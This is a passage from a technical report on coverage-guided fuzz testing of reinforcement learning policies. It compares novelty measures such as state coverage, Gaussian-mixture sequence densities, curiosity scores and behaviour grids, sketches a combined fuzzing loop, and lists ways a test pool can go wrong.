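The search scales all three terms to between 0 and 1. The coverage term is the number of states that the sequence visits for the first time, divided by the highest such number in the current generation. If one sequence reaches 30 new states and the best reaches 60, their coverage terms are 0.5 and 1. The weight of 2 emphasizes exploration.

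The paper's text gives the correct definition to implement, but its printed formula subtracts the sets in the wrong order. If earlier generations visited states A, B, C and D, a sequence that stays in A has no new states, but the printed formula would count three (B, C and D).

Counting exact states also fails if the state includes something that always changes. With a clock in the state, Mario would reach a new state at every step even if he stood still. The researchers suggest leaving elapsed time out of the state in their initial search so that the search can merge similar states. The coverage count needs to leave out elapsed time too.

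### How probable a sequence is

A grid of states does not record their order. Pang and colleagues' fuzzer, MDPFuzz, therefore estimates how probable a whole sequence of states is, given the sequences it has already recorded. A low estimate means the sequence is unfamiliar.

The estimate uses Gaussian mixtures. A Gaussian is a bell curve, and a mixture is a weighted sum of K of them:

p(s) = φ₁ N(s | μ₁, Σ₁) + … + φ_K N(s | μ_K, Σ_K)

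Each curve N has a centre μ, a spread Σ and a weight φ, and the weights add up to 1. The result p(s) is a density, which is high where recorded states are common and low where they are rare. MDPFuzz uses one mixture for single states, p(s), and another for pairs of successive states, p(s, s′). Dividing the second by the first gives the density of the next state when the current one is known. In a Markov process nothing earlier affects the next state, so the density of a sequence of M states is

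p(s₀, …, s_M₋₁) = p(s₀) × product over t = 0, …, M − 2 of p(sₜ, sₜ₊₁) / p(sₜ)

The two mixtures are much easier to model than complete sequences. In CARLA, Pang and colleagues recorded 100 states of 17 numbers each, so a model of the complete sequence would have 1,700 variables, while the mixtures have 17 and 34.

Here is a small example. Let s be a car's sideways distance from the centre of its lane, in units that make its spread equal to 1. The first mixture is a single bell curve centred on 0, and the second is a two-dimensional bell curve in which successive positions have a correlation of 0.8. These curves give the following densities:

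- p(0) = 0.3989 and p(1.5) = 0.1295
- p(0, 0) = 0.2653 and p(1.5, 1.5) = 0.0760
- p(0, 1.5) = p(1.5, 0) = 0.0117

| What the car does | States | Calculation | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays in the centre | 0, 0, 0 | 0.3989 × (0.2653 / 0.3989) × (0.2653 / 0.3989) | 0.176 |
| Stays to one side | 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 | 0.1295 × (0.0760 / 0.1295) × (0.0760 / 0.1295) | 0.045 |
| Swerves out and back | 0, 1.5, 0 | 0.3989 × (0.0117 / 0.3989) × (0.0117 / 0.1295) | 0.001 |

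With Pang and colleagues' threshold of τ = 0.01, only the swerve counts as new. The movement between its two positions is unusual, but both positions also occur in the other two sequences, so state coverage would not rise if the swerve came last.

When MDPFuzz finds a sequence below the threshold, it updates both mixtures. In Pang and colleagues' illustration, a sequence has a density of 0.008 before the update and 0.048 afterwards. Similar sequences will then be above the threshold and no longer count as new. The update method, DynEM, extends online expectation-maximisation, which adjusts a mixture as new data come in and does not refit it to everything recorded so far. In its standard form, online expectation-maximisation keeps a few running averages for each bell curve and changes them by

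new average = (1 − γ) × old average + γ × value from the new state

With γ = 0.01 and a single curve centred on 0, one state at 1.5 moves the centre to 0.015. A hundred such states in a row would move it to about 0.95. Older states gradually lose their influence, so a situation that has not occurred for a long time can count as new again.

With the update, the density calculation takes the same time however many sequences came before. Pang and colleagues measured it at 0.25 seconds in CARLA, whereas comparing a new sequence with each stored sequence took 54 seconds when there were 1,000 and 157 seconds when there were 3,000.

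The threshold is hard to interpret because it applies to a density, which, unlike a probability, can be greater than 1 and depends on the units. If the tester switched from metres to centimetres, the same driving would give single-state densities 100 times smaller, pair densities 10,000 times smaller, and a density for a 100-state sequence 10²⁰⁰ times smaller. The density also depends on the length of the episode. If the ratio at each step is about 0.9, a hundred steps multiply the density by 0.00003, and if it is about 1.1, they multiply it by almost 14,000. A threshold that suits one task may therefore accept everything or nothing in another.

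*Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)* (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2024) found that the software Pang and colleagues released also differs from their formula. The software limits every ratio to at most 1, so each further step can lower the density but never raise it. It updates the single-state mixture with only the first state of a sequence and the pair mixture with 10% of the states. Pang and colleagues told Mazouni and colleagues that this was a good compromise between speed and accuracy, and that the mixtures were not powerful enough to estimate long sequences. The settings in the code also varied between tasks, although Pang and colleagues confirmed that they had used K = 10, τ = 0.01 and γ = 0.01.

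### Curiosity as a prediction error

CureFuzz detects unfamiliar states with two small neural networks, neither of which is the policy. The first, the target network, has random weights that never change. The second, the predictor, has the same structure and learns to reproduce the target's output. He and colleagues took the idea from random network distillation, a method that encourages reinforcement learning agents to explore. The curiosity score of a state s is the squared difference between the two outputs:

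r(s) = ‖target(s) − predictor(s)‖²

The target's output has no meaning in itself. It only gives the predictor something to learn. After training on many similar states, the predictor reproduces the target well in that part of the state space and the error is small. In a part it has seldom seen, the error is usually large. (The introduction to He and colleagues' paper describes this as predicting subsequent states, but in their algorithm both networks receive the same state.)

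For each episode, CureFuzz does the following:

1. It runs the policy and records the sequence of states.
2. It calculates r(s) for the first state.
3. It trains the predictor on that state, with a penalty on large weights to limit overfitting.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 for every other state.
5. It takes the average of the errors as the episode's novelty score.

Suppose the target returns (0.6, −0.2) for a state and the predictor returns (0.1, 0.2). The error is 0.5² + 0.4² = 0.41. After some training the predictor returns (0.5, −0.1), and the error falls to 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02.

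Averaging makes this score less sensitive to brief events. If 199 states in an episode have an error of 0.02 and one has an error of 0.41, the average is 0.022, almost the same as for a completely familiar episode. A car that drives normally and then meets something new in the last tenth of a second would get a low score, whereas a rule based on cells would count the episode as new because of that one state. A tester who cares about brief events could use the highest error in the episode, or the average of the ten highest, but an odd state with no practical importance would then have more influence.

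The scores also change over time because the predictor keeps learning. A score of 0.1 may be ordinary in the first hour and unusually high in the tenth. Even within one episode, a long stretch of similar states lowers the predictor's errors on the later ones. To compare scores from different times directly, the tester has to run all the stored sequences through one saved copy of the predictor.

Unlike MDPFuzz's density, this score needs no assumption about bell curves, and the computation it requires grows only in proportion to the number of variables. But it scores each state separately. If the predictor had already learned the positions 0 and 1.5, the swerving car would get a low curiosity score, because neither network receives any information about the previous state.

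### Comparing partial episodes and final states

All the measures so far need the complete episode, which takes a long time to run in a slow simulator. A fuzzer could instead compare the beginning of an episode with earlier ones and stop early if the rest is likely to be similar. To do this, it would use a network trained to turn the first states into a short list of numbers, so that similar sequences get similar lists, and compare this list with those of earlier episodes. SeqDivFuzz is meant to work this way, although Kang and colleagues describe it only as relying primarily on state coverage.

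If the fuzzer stops 60% of 200-step episodes after 50 steps, the average length falls to 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 200 = 110 steps, which leaves time for about 80% more episodes. But a failure may follow a familiar beginning. If a cyclist appears only at step 150, a fuzzer that stops at step 50 will miss any crash the cyclist would have caused.

According to He and colleagues, the similarity measure in a test generator they call G-Model can judge the novelty only of the state in which an episode ends. G-Model is a diffusion model, a network that learns to turn random noise into realistic samples. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) says that each round fine-tunes the model on randomly sampled test cases, and the model then produces a batch of new ones. G-Model competes with He and colleagues' own fuzzer, but any measure that considers only final states has this limitation.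 A car that hits a wall after braking too late and a car that hits the same wall after steering into it would have nearly the same final state, even though the two policies need different repairs.

Final states take little space to store and are easy to inspect. A tester can score a new final state by its average distance from the nearest earlier ones, without having to align sequences of different lengths.

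### A grid of behaviours

Quality-diversity search, a family of evolutionary algorithms, summarises each episode in a few numbers that describe how the policy went about the task. In *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning*, each episode is a point on a plane, and a grid of 50 × 50 cells covers the plane. The two numbers depend on the task:

| Task | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
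| LunarLander | Horizontal position at first contact with the ground | Vertical velocity at first contact |
| BipedalWalker | Average distance relative to the goal | Average angle of the body |
| Taxi | Actions taken to pick up the passenger | Actions taken to drop the passenger off |

Behaviour coverage is the number of cells that contain at least one episode. To measure the diversity of failures, the researchers count only cells that contain at least one failed episode. The count can be informative with 2,500 cells and 5,000 tests per run, but it could not be with a grid over all 24 variables of the walking robot's state.

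The two search algorithms in the study use this description differently. MAP-Elites works with the grid and keeps the test with the lowest reward in each cell. Novelty Search ignores reward and has no fixed cells. It calculates

novelty = average distance to the three nearest recorded behaviours

and records a behaviour if this is above a threshold, which the researchers set to 0.005 for LunarLander and BipedalWalker and to 0.9 for Taxi. If the three nearest behaviours in LunarLander are at distances of 0.002, 0.004 and 0.012, the average is 0.006 and the episode counts as new. The thresholds differ so much partly because the Taxi behaviours are whole numbers of actions, so any two different ones are at least 1 apart.

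The grid stays small because the tester leaves out almost all the details of each situation. Two walking robots with the same average distance and body angle fall into the same cell even if one limps and the other hops.

### What DRLFuzz counts as coverage

Wan, Li and colleagues (2024) introduced a fuzzer called DRLFuzz in *Coverage-guided fuzzing for deep reinforcement learning systems*. The paper's abstract does not specify what the fuzzer counts as covered, which could be neurons, states, starting positions or something else. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* calls DRLFuzz a white-box method, meaning one with access to the inside of the network, but does not specify what it counts as covered either.

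The white-box label does not show whether DRLFuzz measures coverage inside the network, because the label also fits the way it mutates inputs. The fuzzer uses the gradient of the Q-network, which estimates future reward. This gradient shows how the estimate changes when each number in the state changes slightly, so it can guide the fuzzer towards starting states with lower estimated reward. A fuzzer could mutate inputs this way and still measure coverage entirely outside the network. Without knowing which coverage signal DRLFuzz uses, we can't count its results as evidence for activation coverage or for state diversity.

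What the abstract does specify is how Wan and colleagues measured the diversity of the failures afterwards. They used the mean pairwise distance, which for n failures is

MPD = sum of the distances between all pairs / (n(n − 1)/2)

and it was 4.6% to 14.1% higher than for a random search. This measure favours failures that are far apart, even if they form tight clusters. Suppose each failure is a point on a line. Failures at 0, 0, 10 and 10 have an MPD of 40/6, or 6.7. Failures at 0, 3.3, 6.7 and 10 have an MPD of only 5.6, although they show four different problems and the first set shows two. Average distance to the nearest neighbour would rank the two sets the other way round, with 0 for the first and 3.3 for the second.

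### Inputs, states, sequences and failures

A claim that some tests are "diverse" can therefore mean quite different things:

- Varied inputs: the starting states or layouts that the tester sets differ from one another.
- Varied states: the policy passes through many different situations, in any order.
- Varied sequences: the policy moves through those situations in different ways.
- Varied failures: the failed episodes differ in how or where they go wrong.

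None of these kinds of variety guarantees the next. Moving a parked car behind the tested vehicle changes the input but may not change the vehicle's behavior. The swerving car visits no new positions but follows a new sequence of positions. A fuzzer can also find thousands of varied sequences in which the policy succeeds.

Measures of variety disagree most clearly on LunarLander in *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning*. MAP-Elites filled 189% more cells with failures than random testing did, and Novelty Search filled 138% more, so by this measure their failures were far more varied. But their failures were also up to 30% more tightly packed than those from random testing, based on the average distance from each failure's final state to its three nearest neighbours.

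This seems to be because the behaviour grid records the first contact with the ground, while the crash can happen later. The researchers suggest that the spacecraft touched down in many different places and then slid into the same edge of the landscape. MDPFuzz instead found slightly more spread-out crashes after similar landings. The first set would be more useful for repairing the policy's landing technique, and the MDPFuzz set for learning which parts of the terrain are dangerous.

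He and colleagues found another disagreement in Coop Navi, where higher state coverage did not lead to more kinds of crash, at least when kinds are counted by grid cell. With 5 bins, CureFuzz covered more of the state cells than G-Model (0.059% compared with 0.021%), but G-Model's crashes occupied more cells (104.8 on average compared with 83.5). Most of G-Model's crashes happened near the edges of the permitted area, while CureFuzz's were more spread out.

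The number of distinct failure types also depends heavily on the size of the cells used to count them. For one of the CARLA policies, CureFuzz found an average of 295 crashes, which fall into 10 types with 5 bins, about 30 with 10 bins and about 89 with 100 bins. MDPFuzz's crashes fall into 9, 18 and 30 types on the same grids. CureFuzz's lead is therefore 11% on the coarsest grid and 200% on the finest, although the crashes are the same. In Coop Navi, nearly every crash has its own cell on the finest grid. G-Model's 185.4 crashes count as 184.6 types, so the number of types adds almost no information to the number of crashes.

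### Choosing the variables and their scales

Each of these measures requires the tester to decide which differences matter. Episodes that differ only in a variable the tester left out count as the same. If the tester includes a variable that has no effect on the policy, the fuzzer can raise its score without testing anything new. For example, in a driving simulator with 100 vehicles, the fuzzer could keep reaching new cells by rearranging the traffic several streets away.

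The scale of each variable matters just as much for measures based on distance. Suppose a state consists of the gap to the car ahead in metres and the steering angle in radians. Reducing the gap from 90 to 80 metres counts as a change of 10, while going from straight ahead to a sharp turn may count as only 0.5, so the fuzzer would mostly collect states that differ in the gap. The usual remedy is to divide each variable by its range. If the gap ranges from 0 to 100 metres and the steering angle from −0.5 to 0.5 radians, the two changes become 0.1 and 0.5.

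Equal scaling still gives every metre the same weight. Closing the gap from 2 metres to 0 now counts as 0.02, a fifth of the change from 90 to 80, although it is the difference between a near miss and a crash. A tester can correct this by using the logarithm of the gap (with a small constant added, because the logarithm of 0 is undefined), making the bins narrower at short distances, or replacing the gap with the time until a collision at the current speeds. Each of these methods includes a judgement about what is dangerous, and so do equal bins, although the judgement is less visible there.

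Some variables need to be recorded in a different form. Angles of 359° and 1° are almost the same direction but fall into the last and first bins, which the tester can avoid by recording the sine and cosine instead. If three agents are interchangeable, swapping their positions creates up to six cells for one situation, unless the tester sorts the agents first. A change in brightness alters every pixel of a camera image, while a distant pedestrian alters only a few, so it is usually better to use object positions from the simulator than to compare images.

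The choice of descriptors can affect the search as well as the measurement. *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning* compared four pairs of descriptors for BipedalWalker, based on quantities such as the force on the joints, the time spent with both legs in the air and the angle of the hips. Novelty Search found 90% more faults than random testing with one pair and about 20% fewer with another. MAP-Elites was less sensitive to the choice and found at least 11.5% more faults than random testing with every pair, probably because it also selects for low reward. All four pairs came from earlier research on this robot and would have seemed sensible beforehand.

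The tester can also group states by how the policy values them. STARLA, the genetic algorithm that evolves episodes from stored data, uses the policy's own estimates of future reward to encode a sequence of states as a string of 0s and 1s. States with the same estimates are treated as the same, even if their raw numbers are very different. But this carries over the policy's mistakes. If the policy gives the same values to an empty road and a road with a cyclist on it, the encoding will merge them and hide the difference that the tester most needs to see.

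If running the simulator takes most of the time, it makes sense to save the full state sequences and calculate several measures from them afterwards. A tester can then change the bins, units or descriptors without rerunning the episodes, and see whether the same tests still stand out. If a different but equally reasonable scale reverses the ranking of two test sets, the measure is not good evidence that either set is more varied.

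## Growing the test pool with both measures

A fuzzer can record activation patterns and states during the same episode, so it can use both to decide which test inputs to keep. Each measure misses changes that the other detects. A car may drive into an unfamiliar part of the state space without switching any neurons, and a small change of speed within one grid cell may switch several.

By early October 2026, no published policy fuzzer appears to have combined the two measures. MDPFuzz uses rewards and states, and Pang and colleagues looked at the neurons only after the fuzzing had ended. Kang and colleagues compared five fuzzers and describe none as guided by neuron activations. *Coverage-Guided Fuzz Testing for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Sheikhi, Kim and colleagues, 2022) tests CPSFuzz on a simulated racing car, and the fuzzer uses only the simulator's data about the car. DRLFuzz, by Wan and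 colleagues, may be an exception, since its coverage signal is unclear.

Fuzzers for networks that handle one input at a time come closer, though they don't have to deal with a sequence of states. *FuzzInsight* (2026) adds measures to the usual neuron coverage, such as surprise coverage, which records how much an input's activations differ from those of the training data. *Fuzzing the brain* (2025), which tests networks that turn camera images into patterns of nerve stimulation, allows coverage to be based on activations, output statistics or safety violations.

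Kang and colleagues recommend combining fuzzing strategies because different fuzzers found crashes from starting points that hardly overlapped. Those fuzzers also differ in speed, mutation and selection, so the small overlap supports running several fuzzers more than it supports merging two measures in one fuzzer.

The algorithm below was put together for this report. Its activation record follows Odena and Goodfellow, and the mutation of starting states and the separate failure set come from MDPFuzz. Nobody appears to have tested whether the combination finds more failures than either part alone.

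### The whole loop

     1  pool, failures, patterns, cells = empty
     2  for each of N random valid inputs x:
     3      TEST(x)
     4  while time remains:
     5      x = SELECT(pool)
     6      y = MUTATE(a copy of x)
     7      if y equals x, or y is not valid: go back to line 5
     8      TEST(y)

     9  TEST(x):
    10      states = the episode that the policy produces from x
    11      P = the activation patterns in states
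    12      C = the grid cells in states
    13      if ORACLE(states) reports a failure:
    14          add a copy of x to failures
    15      else if P has a pattern not in patterns, or C a cell not in cells:
    16          add a copy of x to pool
    17          add P to patterns and C to cells

Lines 1 to 3 fill the pool. Pang and colleagues spent two hours on random sampling before each 12-hour run. Kang and colleagues fixed the number of starting inputs at 10,000 for MountainCar, 1,000 for BipedalWalker and 100 for CARLA, where episodes are much slower. The loop above starts with a smaller pool than MDPFuzz because it stores only the starting inputs that add something, while MDPFuzz stores them all.

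The validity check in line 7 depends on the task. For BipedalWalker, Pang and colleagues start every course with 20 frames of flat ground and put flat ground between any two obstacles, so that a good policy can always get through. They keep every aircraft's speed below 1,100 feet per second for ACAS Xu, whose networks steer an aircraft away from others.

The oracle in line 13 checks every episode, whether or not the episode reached anything new. If it finds a failure, the input goes into the failure set instead of the pool, as in MDPFuzz, so the fuzzer doesn't mutate inputs that already fail.

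Line 17 updates the coverage record only when an input enters the pool. Published versions of MDPFuzz differ on this point. In Pang and colleagues' printed algorithm, any unfamiliar sequence updates the record, even if it ends in a crash, while the version printed in Mazouni and colleagues' replication only counts sequences from inputs that enter the pool. If an episode that crashes after reaching an unvisited cell updates the record, the fuzzer will treat the next episode that reaches the cell as familiar. It may then discard that episode even if it ends safely, leaving the pool with no input from which to explore that area. A tester who wants to report total coverage can keep a second record that includes the failures.

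### Choosing which input to mutate

SELECT could pick inputs at random with equal probability. MDPFuzz instead favours inputs where a small change has a large effect. It adds a small random change Δs to a starting state s, runs another episode, and compares the total rewards:

energy(s) = |reward(s) − reward(s + Δs)| / ‖Δs‖

"Energy" is a term from software fuzzing for an input's claim on the fuzzer's time. The fuzzer selects input k with probability energy(k) divided by the sum of all energies in the pool. Here are three inputs, each changed by a distance of 0.1:

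| Input | Reward before | Reward after | Energy | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 90 | 88 | 20 | 4% |
| Y | 90 | 40 | 500 | 96% |
| Z | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0% |

Y is probably close to a point where the policy's behaviour changes sharply, so it is a promising place to look for failures. But Z has the lowest reward, and the fuzzer will never select it. This can happen in MountainCar, where the reward only counts steps, because a slightly different start often takes the same number of steps. Adding a small constant to every energy gives such inputs a chance of being selected.

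Estimating energy takes at least one extra episode for each input that enters the pool. With one extra episode per input, the estimates use about 9% of all episodes if the fuzzer keeps 10% of its inputs, and half if it keeps every input.

MDPFuzz also does not lower an input's energy after selecting it many times. An input with an energy of 500 among 1,000 others with an energy of 1 would get a third of all selections until other high-energy inputs arrived. CPSFuzz avoids this by counting how often it has used each input and factoring that count into later selections.

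Energy can also combine several signals. In CureFuzz, He and colleagues base it on the novelty score, the estimated chance that mutating the input will lead to new situations, and the estimated chance that it will lead to a crash. In the combined loop, a tester could similarly raise the energy of inputs that reached a rare pattern or cell. Combining signals is safer in selection than in admission, because the fuzzer may still select a low-energy input later but can't return to one it has discarded.

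### Random walks that favour trouble

In planning puzzles, a short random walk from a stored state can replace MUTATE in line 6. Steinmetz and colleagues start each walk from a randomly chosen state in the pool. Without a bias, every action that doesn't provably make the task unsolvable is equally likely.

With the policy-quality bias, the fuzzer tries each action and runs the policy from the resulting state before choosing one. The longer the policy needs to reach the goal after an action, the more likely the fuzzer is to choose that action. If the policy needs 10 steps after one action and 30 after another, the probabilities are 25% and 75%. If the policy fails after a third action, the fuzzer immediately submits the resulting state to the pool and gives that action a probability of zero. The walk therefore continues elsewhere, which keeps the pool from filling with neighbouring states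 that share one bug.

With the bias, the policy avoidably failed to reach the goal from 64.4% of pool states in Blocksworld, up from 8.5%, and from 50.9% in Transport, up from 17.7%. In MatchingBlocksworld, which has dead ends, the share fell from 5.9% to 1.1%. The bias is also slow to compute. One call to these policies typically took at least 0.2 seconds, so choosing a single action would take more than three minutes with ten possible actions and 100-step runs. Biased walks therefore took longer to find their first bugs, but tended to find more over several hours.

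A long run is not always a bad one, because the goal may simply be far away. Eisenhut, Schuler and colleagues (2024), in *New Fuzzing Biases for Action Policy Testing*, therefore look at the shape of the run. For two states a and b on it, with a before b, let c be the cost of the policy's path from a to b. Let d(a, b) be an estimate of the cheapest path from a to b, and g(a) an estimate of the cheapest path from a to the goal. Each bias is the highest value of one of these expressions over all such pairs:

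- Loopiness: c − d(b, a). It is high if the policy has travelled far but could easily return to where it was.
- Detour: c − d(a, b). It is high if there was a much shorter way to the same place.
- Surface: c − (g(a) − g(b)). It is high if the policy has spent a lot without getting closer to the goal.

Suppose a robot takes 8 steps from a to b, although the shortest path between them is 2 steps in either direction, and its distance from the goal rises from 10 to 11. Loopiness and detour are both 8 − 2 = 6, and surface is 8 − (10 − 11) = 9. If getting back from b to a took 20 steps, as it might on a one-way street, loopiness would be 8 − 20 = −12, but detour would still be 6.

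Eisenhut and colleagues also limit the computation spent on the bias. The fuzzer follows the policy for at most 50 steps from each possible next state, and for at most 200 steps in total before it chooses an action. If the policy fails from one of these states, the walk goes directly to that state, whereas Steinmetz and colleagues' walk avoids such states after submitting them. This should produce more bug states, but more of them may be neighbours.

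At least one of the new biases beat both older methods (no bias and path cost) in 8 of 12 tasks for one type of policy and 4 of 6 for another. In Beluga, a task based on unloading aircraft parts, the oracle confirmed 35.9% of the pool states as bugs with unbiased walks, 41.7% with path cost and 51.8% with the detour bias. Many of the gains over path cost were small, and in Floortile unbiased walks beat path cost and all three new biases when these used estimated distances. With exact distances, a positive detour or surface value from a solvable state proves that the state is a bug. Exact distances raised the surface bias's share of confirmed bugs in Floortile from 3.9% to 31.4%. Elsewhere the gain was usually small or absent, so Eisenhut and colleagues doubt that further biases would help much.

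Most simulators don't estimate the distance between two states, so the shape measures are hard to use outside planning. Path cost is easier to transfer to other settings. A tester who can save and restore a driving simulator's state could try several actions, let the policy continue driving after each, and favour those that led to a low reward.

### The admission rule in MDPFuzz

MDPFuzz adds an input that did not crash to the pool if either of two conditions holds:

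reward(child) < reward(parent) or density(child) < τ

The density measures how familiar the sequence of states is, and a low value means the sequence is new. The reward condition steers the search toward lower rewards. If the parent earned 80 and the child 75, the child enters the pool, and its children must earn less than 75 to qualify on reward. Children that earn 75 or more can still qualify by producing an unfamiliar sequence.

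The reward condition is easy to meet because a drop of any size is enough. If the reward varies smoothly with the starting state, a very small random change to that state lowers the reward about as often as it raises it. The fuzzer would then keep about half of such mutations, even if the episodes are almost identical to their parents'. A tester who adds the reward condition to line 15 should therefore require a minimum drop, such as 5% of the usual range of rewards.

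*Fuzzing the brain* uses a stricter rule and adds an input to the pool only if that input raises total coverage. Line 15 applies the same rule to two totals, one for patterns and one for cells.

### Four ways to combine the measures

The three-neuron toy policy from earlier shows how the choice of rule affects the pool. Its state is a position p and a velocity v, and the grid has cells 0.5 wide in both. All the velocities below lie between 0 and 0.5, so only two cells matter: an inner one with p from 0 to 0.5 and an outer one with p from 0.5 to 1. The pool starts out empty, and the episodes run in alphabetical order. (The states only illustrate the bookkeeping and do not follow a real car's motion.)

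| Episode | States (p, v) | Pattern | Cells | What it adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.2, 0.1), (0.3, 0.2) | 110 | Inner | A pattern and a cell |
| B | (0.7, 0.1), (0.9, 0.2) | 110 | Outer | A cell |
| C | (0.2, 0.3), (0.1, 0.4) | 100 | Inner | A pattern |
| D | (0.3, 0.1), (0.8, 0.3) | 110 | Inner, outer | Nothing |

A fuzzer that uses only activation patterns would discard B, and one that uses only cells would discard C. In C the velocity is greater than the position, which turns off the second neuron and changes the formula for the braking force from 2p to p + v.

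D adds nothing to either measure, so the fuzzer discards it if it passes. If it fails, it belongs in the failure set. A program that checked coverage first and ran the oracle only on inputs it was going to keep would miss this failure. D is also the only episode in which the car moves from the inner cell to the outer one, so a fuzzer that recorded pairs of successive cells would count it as new.

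If all four episodes pass, four possible rules treat them as follows:

| Rule | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either signal | Keep | Keep | Keep | Discard |
| Weighted sum, w = 0.7 | Keep | Discard | Keep | Discard |
| Separate queues | Both queues | State queue | Activation queue | Discard |
| Pattern-and-cell pairs | Keep | Keep | Keep | Discard |

Line 15 uses the either-signal rule, which needs no weights but admits at least as many inputs as the less selective measure would alone. If 87% of episodes contain a new activation pattern, the fuzzer will keep at least 87% of its inputs, and the state measure will hardly affect the pool.

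For the weighted sum, each episode gets the score

score = w × (share of its patterns that are new) + (1 − w) × (share of its cells that are new)

and the fuzzer keeps it if the score is at least 0.5. B scores 1 − w and C scores w. With w = 0.7 the fuzzer keeps C and discards B, with w = 0.3 it does the opposite, and with w = 0.5 it keeps both. Nothing in the task shows which weight is right. Long episodes are also at a disadvantage, because one new pattern among 50 contributes only 0.02 × w. Counting new patterns instead of taking their share would favour long episodes. Using MDPFuzz's density in such a sum would be harder still, since its size depends on the units and the length of the episode.

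With separate queues, the fuzzer keeps one pool for each measure and alternates between them. Suppose 10,000 inputs have added a pattern and 50 others have added a cell. In a shared pool with equal chances, the 50 would get about 0.5% of the selections, but with two queues they get half. The tester can also record which queue led to each failure to learn which measure is more useful for this policy. However, a useless measure still uses half of the fuzzer's time until the tester notices.

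Pair coverage counts each combination of a pattern and a cell. Any new pattern or cell also creates a new pair, so the fuzzer keeps everything the either-signal rule would keep, and sometimes more. Suppose one episode has visited (−0.3, 0.1), with pattern 000, and (−0.1, −0.3), with pattern 010. A later episode visits (−0.3, −0.1), which has the first state's pattern and lies in the second state's cell. Neither the pattern nor the cell is new, but no test has combined them, so only the pair rule would keep the episode.

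In a policy without memory, pairing cells with patterns splits each cell wherever a neuron switches. The toy policy has 16 cells and 7 patterns, which would give 112 pairs if every combination could occur. The lines where neurons switch cut only 8 of the cells in two, so there are only 24 pairs, leaving aside states exactly on a border. A policy with thousands of neurons could have far too many pairs. MDPFuzz completed only about 1,900 tests in 12 hours in Kang and colleagues' CARLA runs, and nearly every test might contain a new pair.

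A pilot run can help with the choice. If each measure alone would admit only a few per cent of episodes, the either-signal rule is the simplest and should work well. If one measure would admit far more than the other, separate queues keep it from dominating the pool. Pairs make sense when both measures saturate early. The weighted sum is hard to recommend as an admission rule because its result depends so much on an arbitrary weight.

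The pool depends on the order of the tests under all of these rules. If D passed and ran first, it would cover pattern 110 and both cells, so A and B would add no coverage. The pool would then contain only D and C, with the same coverage as A, B and C. Two runs of the same fuzzer can therefore end with quite different pools, and the number of inputs in a pool does not measure its quality.

### When the pool goes wrong

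A fuzzer with a badly tuned pool still runs episodes and may still report failures, so the tester has to look for tuning problems. It helps to store each input's parent, random seed, generation (the number of mutations since the original input) and reason for admission.

If one measure is too fine, the fuzzer keeps every input. The pool then grows by one with each test, and each input gets less than one turn on average. To detect this, the tester can plot the share of inputs admitted in successive blocks of, say, 200 tests, separately for patterns and cells. A curve that stays near 100% shows which measure is too fine.

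**The fuzzer keeps nothing.** The admission rate in the same plot drops to zero. Pang and colleagues saw something similar when they tested ACAS Xu with only the reward condition. After about four hours the fuzzer found hardly any new crashes, and it soon stopped because it had run out of inputs. An admission rate of zero may mean that the tests have reached everything they can, that the measure is too coarse, or that the program has a bug. To check for a bug, the tester can run episodes A to D through the program, which should put A, B and C in the pool, and D in the failure set if the oracle marks it as a failure. To see whether the measure is too coarse, the tester can apply a finer grid to the saved states and check whether recent episodes still differ.

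**The pool fills with near-copies.** Two almost identical starts on either side of a cell border can both enter the pool. Faulty mutation has a similar effect. Mazouni and colleagues found that the released MDPFuzz code for BipedalWalker left the input unchanged in about 20% of mutations, because someone had commented out the lines that prevented this. The check in line 7 catches exact copies. For near-copies, the tester can measure the distance from each input to its nearest neighbour in the pool and count how many inputs descend from the same original. If most of the pool descends from two or three inputs, the selection rule is probably too greedy.

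Near-copies can also appear in the failure set. In CARLA, MDPFuzz found an average of 291 crashes, which Kang and colleagues' clustering method sorted by behaviour into only 2 groups, probably the fewest it can return. Random testing found 157 crashes in 6.2 groups. The groups can reflect real differences in behaviour. In BipedalWalker, sampled crashes from one group were forward falls at low speed, and those from another were backward falls. CPSFuzz scores a set of failures so that an identical failure adds nothing and a similar one adds less than a different one. In Sheikhi and colleagues' illustration, two well-separated failures score 2.0, and a third close to one of them raises the score only to 2.595.

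**Inputs drift towards impossible situations as small mutations add up.** If each generation shifts a car's position by random noise with a spread of one metre, the typical shift after 100 generations is ten metres. The validity check therefore has to apply fixed limits, not just compare each input with its parent. The check itself also needs testing. Pang and colleagues report that CARLA's built-in validation accepted all of their mutated starts, which could mean that the starts were valid or that the check was lenient. Submitting a few clearly impossible starts, such as two overlapping cars, would help show which. Running a second policy on samples from early and late generations is also useful. If that policy fails on 2% of the early inputs and 40% of the late ones, the inputs have become either much harder or impossible, and someone should inspect them.

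A storage error can produce invalid inputs much faster. In MDPFuzz's released code for Coop Navi, the pool stored references to the starting states instead of copies. The simulator changed these states as the episode ran, so the pool ended up containing final states, in which the agents had already collided or finished. Mazouni and colleagues point out that mutating such states is likely to produce very short episodes, so a sudden fall in average episode length is a warning sign. The tester can check directly by rerunning a few stored inputs and comparing the episodes with the original recordings.

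**The episodes differ only because the simulator is random.** In CARLA, vehicles choose their direction at random when they enter an intersection, and Mazouni and colleagues know of no way to control this completely. The same start can therefore reach different cells, and the fuzzer will attribute the difference to the mutation when the traffic caused it. Randomness can also distort energy estimates. If two runs from the same start differ by 30 in reward, a change of 0.1 in the start can appear to have an energy of 300 even if it has no effect.

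To detect this, the tester can rerun some pool inputs without mutating them and see how often the repeats count as new. If mutated inputs count as new 12% of the time and exact repeats 11%, nearly all the apparent novelty comes from the simulator. The best remedy, where possible, is to fix the random seed and store it as part of the test input. Otherwise, the fuzzer can run each promising input three times and keep it only if at least two runs reach the same new pattern or cell. This takes more time, but only for inputs that looked new in the first run. The tester should also rerun failures and record how often each one recurs.

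## Checking whether coverage guidance finds more failures than cheaper testing

A growing pool shows that the fuzzer keeps reaching new patterns or states, but the tester wants to find failures. Random testing also finds failures, as does a fuzzer that mutates inputs without calculating coverage. Coverage guidance is worthwhile only if it finds more failures than these simpler methods in the same time on the same computer. Most of the research on this question concerns MDPFuzz and its successors, which measure the novelty of states rather than of activation patterns.

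### The original case for MDPFuzz

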